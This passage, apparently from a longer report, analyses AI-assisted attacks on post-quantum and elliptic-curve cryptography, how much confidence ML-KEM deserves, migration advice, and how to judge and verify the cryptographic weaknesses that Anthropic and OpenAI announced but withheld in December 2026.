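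Memory is the most disputed item, because most gate counts include no gates for fetching a stored vector. Daniel Apon and Daniel J. Bernstein argued about this on NIST's mailing list (*Improved Dual Lattice Attack*, 2022) after MATZOV announced its faster attack on Kyber. Apon pointed out that these methods have always needed a lot of memory, and Bernstein answered that the best available estimates "aren't comforting for Kyber". A difference of a few bits can decide whether a scheme officially meets its target, but it doesn't affect whether anyone could carry out the attack.

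### Where to expect more from AI

Matthew Green expects AI to make more progress against public-key schemes than against ciphers. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, he compares designing a cipher to driving a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. He thinks more hours of intelligence probably won't break a cipher, and in July he saw no sign that models had the kind of new insight that might. If models develop that insight, he hopes they will also help design stronger ciphers.

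Green thinks too few people have studied even the old public-key problems, such as RSA, to be sure that no good attacks remain. He also sees the HAWK attack as a more thorough use of known tools, which is work that models do well and specialists may not have time for.

The evidence since July mostly supports him. The only serious candidate for standardization that AI has eliminated is a public-key scheme, and the November quantum algorithm also concerns public-key problems. AI attacks on AES, LEA, Serpent and Keccak have not broken the full versions. SpoC is a partial exception because it is symmetric and an attack broke its full version, though without exploiting any weakness in its scrambling procedure.

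Green considers the timing fortunate because the world is replacing its public-key schemes anyway. A flaw that models find now does less damage than it would after everyone has switched.

### How much confidence ML-KEM deserves

Most of the world is moving to ML-KEM, and Bernstein has long argued that its supporters are too confident. The cr.yp.to blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), published five months before the November algorithm, makes that case. The immediate issue was a proposal to let web connections rely on ML-KEM alone, without an elliptic-curve key exchange as well.

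He was answering a specific defence of ML-KEM. Its main claim was that no known attack on the sizes in use exploits the module structure, at rank two or above, to do better than general lattice methods. Bernstein objects that each qualification removes a real risk from view:

- General lattice methods keep improving. A 2010 paper put the work to break a 256-dimensional scheme at about 2^150 operations, and later papers removed so many bits that designers had to move to much larger dimensions. Two more speedups appeared in October and December 2025.
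- Even the narrow claim is false as it stands. A paper of February 2026 used the module structure to save a few bits against ML-KEM.
- The proof that links ML-KEM to its lattice problem is loose, so it allows the scheme to be weaker than the problem by many bits. Bernstein had exploited a simpler gap of this kind in FrodoKEM. An attacker who saw 2^40 ciphertexts sent to one key could decrypt one of them with a large but feasible computation.
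- ML-KEM's software has had its own problems, including three rounds of urgent fixes for leaks through timing.

The second part of the defence was a proof that solving random examples of Module-LWE would let someone solve even the hardest examples of another lattice problem. Bernstein replies that the proof applies only to far larger schemes. The most careful version he cites doesn't work even for 10,000 dimensions, and ML-KEM has at most 1,024.

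Other cryptographers judge the record more favourably. After Chen's claimed attack failed in 2024, Craig Gentry said the situation was back where it had been and people should go ahead with NIST's choices, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. Tal Rabin, on the same panel, called the assumptions behind such schemes partly a social belief system, in which people trust a scheme more the longer it goes unbroken. She also wanted researchers to look for new assumptions to build on. After publishing its own attack, Anthropic still ranked ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available, The Block reported.

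The defenders have the stronger argument on known attacks. Losing a few bits of security still leaves ML-KEM far too hard for anyone to break, and larger versions exist. Bernstein's stronger point is that a list of failures to date can't rule out attacks that nobody has published. In June he asked whether the line between rank one and higher ranks would hold. In November an algorithm crossed it, though only in theory and at sizes far larger than those in use. People should take his question more seriously as a result, even though the algorithm doesn't make ML-KEM any easier to break today.

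### Revising an estimate

A new attack can change three things, and it helps to work through them separately:

1. **The work at the sizes in use.** Take the cheapest known attack on the deployed version before and after, in the same unit. If the new attack isn't the cheapest, the estimate stays where it is.
2. **How fast the work grows with size.** This determines how much security a larger version will add, and whether a repair is possible.
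3. **Confidence that nothing much better exists.** This is a judgement. It should fall if the attack opens up a new line of research, and rise if capable people and models have tried hard and failed. Findings that laboratories announce but withhold can affect only this item, since nobody else can calculate anything from them.

Applied to the cases in this section, the procedure gives quite different answers:

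| Result | Work at the sizes in use | Growth with size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-round AES | Unchanged | No new rounds | Hardly changes |
| 13-round LEA | Unchanged | No new rounds | Hardly changes |
| HAWK | Much lower, though still impractical | Still exponential, with about half the exponent | Lower for schemes that disguise a simple lattice |
| Rainbow | Practical for the smallest version | Still exponential | Much lower |
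| SIKE | Practical for every version | Polynomial instead of exponential | None left in that design |
| 2026 quantum algorithm | Unchanged for ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Much slower if the degree rises and the rank stays fixed | Somewhat lower for structured lattices |

Anthropic followed this pattern when it revised its confidence after the quantum algorithm. It reported no practical effect, lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and raised its confidence in unstructured ones, according to The Free Press Journal.

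### Advice to users

CIRG, the review group that assessed the quantum algorithm, recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. People who delay would still be relying on RSA and elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer operations than the new attack on lattices needs. That threat is also getting closer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* mentions a paper from 23 November in which AI-assisted optimisation made the theoretical quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient.

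Governments have kept their timetables for moving to post-quantum cryptography. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still wants organisations to finish planning by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and complete the move by 2035. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to replace key exchange in their most important systems, and a year longer to replace signatures. Key exchange is more urgent because attackers who record traffic today could decrypt it later, whereas forging a signature later doesn't affect past logins.

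The group also advises choosing the highest security level an application can support. Homeland Security Newswire's *Anthropic’s Infeasible Attack Is No Reason to Delay Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency had already recommended the strongest settings. For ML-KEM, a higher security level means a higher rank. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* notes that the degree, on which the new algorithm's advantage depends, stays the same. The larger versions therefore add protection against older attacks and, as far as anyone knows, against the new one too.

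Another recommendation is to combine schemes that depend on different mathematics. In a hybrid key exchange, the two sides run both schemes and mix the results into one key, so an attacker has to break both. If one scheme had a 5% chance of failing over some period and the other had a 20% chance, the chance of both failing would be 1%, provided the failures were independent. The elliptic-curve part adds less than 3% to the data sent.

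Pairing ML-KEM with an elliptic curve protects against software bugs and any new attack that runs on ordinary computers, but not against the November algorithm, because a machine able to run that algorithm could also break the elliptic curve. To protect against it, users need a second post-quantum scheme of a different kind. The lattice results don't affect SLH-DSA, a signature standard based on hash functions. For key exchange, NIST chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a backup in 2025. CIRG wants NIST to give priority to more such alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

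Finally, the group advises building systems that can switch algorithms quickly. HAWK's designers could withdraw it overnight because nobody was using it, but replacing a scheme in service is much slower. The security company QuSecure told MeriTalk that applications and devices often ship with their own cryptography, so an organisation has to update each one separately. Forescout's Vedere Labs suggests keeping a current list of where cryptography is used, including on specialised devices that may be hard to upgrade.

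## Judging findings that are announced but withheld

When a company announces an attack but keeps the details secret, outsiders can't run it, read a proof or recalculate the resources it needs. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement that withheld such details. It announced that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

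### What the companies said and left out

The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers of 30 November. They also say there is no immediate threat to the public. They reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them, and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

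The companies want people to move to the post-quantum standards because those rest on different mathematics, so the likely targets are RSA, elliptic curves and related older systems. The word "separately" suggests that each team's work supports the other's, but the companies don't say that both found the same weakness.

The public accounts leave out which scheme is affected, how much computation an attack would need, whether it requires a quantum computer, whether anyone has run it, and how much of the work the models did. The closest thing to outside confirmation is a statement by Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. His statement is some evidence that the finding is genuine, since his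 agency didn't make the discovery, but a valid attack can still require far too much computation to run.

The reassurances are also narrow. The NSA and two other US agencies ruled out an "immediate and widespread threat" in their statement of 2 December, but an attack that only a rich government could afford might be immediate without being widespread. The companies ruled out an immediate threat "to the public", which doesn't clearly cover governments or banks. This wording is a reason not to rely on the reassurances, but it isn't evidence of a hidden danger, because officials may not have chosen their words that carefully.

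### Three signals and what they would look like

The findings count as strong if a wealthy attacker could use them to break keys now in use, today or in a few years, and as weak if they reduce the computation theoretically needed for an attack that remains infeasible.

| Signal | Expected if strong | Expected if weak | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government call for migration | Urgent instructions to replace particular schemes | A reminder of existing deadlines | A call to speed up at once, with some older schemes allowed as stopgaps |
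| Reported request to pause research | Early and secret, with work confined to a vetted team | No request, or one about publication only | Early and secret, with work confined to a small team |
| The companies' own migration | Replacement within weeks or months | No change to a plan lasting several years | Completion moved up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |

The call for migration has other possible explanations. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* points out that it came 30 days before a rule requiring quantum-resistant algorithms in new national security purchases. A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* guessed that a rumour about RSA had prompted it. But the agencies cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed, so neither the deadline nor the rumour can fully explain the call.

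The pause request is less certain. The New York Times reported it from unnamed sources, and *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed it. The request apparently came weeks earlier, before the rumours, so it can't have been a reaction to them. The news agency AFP took the joint statement as a sign that the companies are still running tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

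If the request is genuine, it is better evidence of what the NSA feared might come next than of what the companies already had. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies hadn't cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials also worried that China might steal the work. An agency with those fears might ask for a pause even if the results so far were weak.

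The migration plan is the best of the three signals because it requires money and engineers' time. A company would be unlikely to leave its own systems exposed until 2027 if it could already recover keys cheaply, and it would have little reason to cut years from its schedule if the attack were only a theoretical curiosity. The plan is consistent with an attack that is expensive now but might become affordable. However, the plan is still only a promise, and the companies may also want to set an example.

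Treating the signals as independent would exaggerate their combined weight. Suppose the two possibilities start equally likely, and each signal is twice as likely if the findings are strong. Three independent signals would raise the odds to eight to one, or 89%. But the companies and the agencies consulted each other about the same findings, so if one of them overestimated the danger, the others probably did too. In the extreme case, the three signals count as one, and the odds are only two to one, or 67%.

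### The case for elliptic curves

The NSA's technical guidance gives more clues about the target. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which implicitly singles out P-256 and other 256-bit curves. The NSA also accepts RSA and P-384 as stopgaps. He concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also expects the attack to run on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentions no leap in quantum hardware that would make a quantum attack urgent.

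The list is weaker evidence than it seems, because the NSA could have produced the same examples without any new discovery. It covers algorithms missing from the NSA's approved lists, and the older of those lists dates from 2015 and already left out P-256 (Wang 2026, *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*). Wang suspects that the agency dropped P-256 because it already knew of an attack, and that AI has now rediscovered it. That is a guess, and only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

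Other hints suggest the same thing. According to Soghoian, Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was "broken", in the cryptographers' sense. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi records that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from the curve. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, but advised people to assume that RSA was affected too.

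There is also a public result that would fit. An elliptic-curve private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, which comes from adding a fixed point G to itself d times. Finding d from Q is called the discrete logarithm problem, and the usual methods need about 2^128 operations on P-256. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes an algorithm for ordinary computers that researchers in Bochum published in late October. On a curve over a b-bit field, it takes time

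2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4))

This grows slightly more slowly than an exponential, but nobody has published a concrete figure for P-256. With a hidden constant of 1 and a base-2 logarithm, the formula would give about 2^152, worse than the old methods. A constant of about 0.53 would bring P-256 down to 2^80 and P-384 to about 2^118. An attack with those figures would explain why the NSA accepts P-384 for now, but nothing public connects the Bochum algorithm to the withheld findings.

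The withheld finding therefore most likely concerns a weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves, but the number of bits of security lost is unknown. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about the curve and answers "No idea" to the question of how badly it is weakened.

### What the November rumours got right

The week before the lattice papers offers a test of this kind of inference, because part of the answer soon became public. On 25 November Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had cryptographic "bombshells". CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'* lists three rumoured breakthroughs, which the technology chief of the wallet maker Ledger had also heard about:

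- **Ring-LWE.** Anthropic did have a result, but it needs a quantum computer and is useless at the sizes in use.
- **Elliptic curves.** The December hints support this rumour, though no one has confirmed it.
- **Factoring.** Aaronson had heard of a polynomial-time algorithm, which would break RSA on ordinary computers. No evidence of one has appeared, and the NSA still accepts RSA as a stopgap.

The rumours were right that the companies had something, but they were a poor guide to how serious it was. They were also right about the topics, but this is less impressive than it looks, because factoring, elliptic curves and lattices underlie nearly all the public-key cryptography that people use or plan to use. The Information, as quoted by int08h, reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to keep AI away from problems in all three areas. Someone who had heard only about that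 warning could have named the same topics.

When the lattice papers turned out to be harmless, many critics made the opposite mistake and decided that the secrecy had been pointless and nothing else was going on, as thezvi describes. Two days later the government disclosed that other findings existed. The investor Nic Carter interpreted the same hints better. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), he gave two possible explanations for the NSA's urgency: a faster attack on factoring or discrete logarithms using ordinary computers, or worry about lattices. The second fits badly with the NSA's advice to adopt lattice schemes, and the joint statement has since nearly ruled it out.

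### Proving a break without revealing it

The companies could have given outsiders proof without revealing their methods. The simplest way to prove a practical attack is to solve a problem that known methods can't. For P-256, someone could turn a hash of the day's headlines into a point Q on the curve, so that nobody could know its private key in advance. If the finder then published the private key d, anyone could multiply the curve's base point G by d and check that the result is Q.

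A finder can demonstrate a withheld attack at full size only if they have the computing power to run it. Someone with an attack on P-256 that takes 2^100 operations could solve a discrete logarithm on a smaller curve instead. On a 160-bit curve, known methods take about 2^80 operations, so a quick solution would be strong evidence of a better method. Outsiders would still have to take the estimate for 256 bits on trust.

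A dated hash commitment works for theoretical attacks too, but it proves less. The finder publishes a hash of the write-up and later releases the write-up itself, so anyone can hash it and confirm that it existed, word for word, on the earlier date. This settles who was first, but the write-up could still be wrong. A cheat could also publish hashes of ten conflicting claims and reveal only the one that turned out to be true.

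The hash has to include a salt, a long random string added to the text. Charles Hoskinson's hash of the lattice paper's title had none, so someone was able to uncover the title by guessing by the end of the next morning. With a 128-bit salt, nobody could have confirmed a correct guess without also finding the right one of 2^128 possible strings.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose the finder has recovered the private key d of a real website and wants to prove it without exposing the key:

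1. The finder picks a random number r and sends the point R = rG.
2. The verifier replies with a random number c.
3. The finder sends s = r + cd, keeping the remainder after division by the size of the group of points.
4. The verifier checks that sG = R + cQ.

Someone who doesn't know d can prepare a convincing answer for one value of c, but is very unlikely to guess which value will come. The verifier can't work out d from s, because r hides it. The proof shows only that the finder has the key, which they might have stolen. A fresh point that nobody chose is therefore a better test.

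For a theoretical attack, the finder has to prove something about the algorithm itself. Google researchers did this in March 2026 for a quantum attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. They kept the circuit secret but published an estimate of the qubits and operations it needs, supported by a zero-knowledge proof. In such a proof, the finder commits to the circuit with a hash, then proves that a checking program counted the circuit's operations and got correct outputs on random inputs. The same approach could cover a Lean proof, which a program can also check. It would suit the seven-round AES attack badly, because much of the evidence for that attack is experimental.

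Anthropic and OpenAI offered no such evidence in their statement. A salted hash would have taken minutes to make, revealed nothing, and let them show later what they knew by 5 December.

### Delay or openness

The case for delaying publication is stronger here than with an ordinary software bug. Programmers can often fix a bug in days, but replacing a signature scheme across the internet takes years, and a published method would help attackers throughout.

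Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when people need time to assess a threat and respond. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution about publishing from slowing research. She argues that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few AI laboratories, so pausing research would leave defenders knowing less while others caught up. The companies cite her in their statement. Her argument counts against the NSA's reported request, but not against keeping the method secret temporarily.

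Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that findings should be withheld only briefly. If both found the same weakness, a third could soon find it too. Announcing a finding may speed up its rediscovery, just as a false report of success restarted the agents' search for the six-round Keccak collision.

Soghoian argues against the present secrecy. NIST's statement of 3 December names no algorithms and doesn't seem to address the private findings. Administrators who don't know what is weak can't decide what to replace first, and he fears a rushed upgrade that takes down important systems. He understands that experts who have seen the findings are sworn to secrecy and would lose access if they spoke. He also wants people outside the intelligence agencies to have a say in decisions about secrecy, because an agency that breaks codes benefits when a weakness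 stays secret.

Most of his objections concern the name of the affected scheme and the approximate computing resources the attack needs, while the case for delay mainly concerns the method. The companies and the government could publish the name and the resource estimate and withhold the method. Attackers would gain little, since the hints already point them to 256-bit curves, and administrators would know whether replacing those curves can wait for a planned upgrade.
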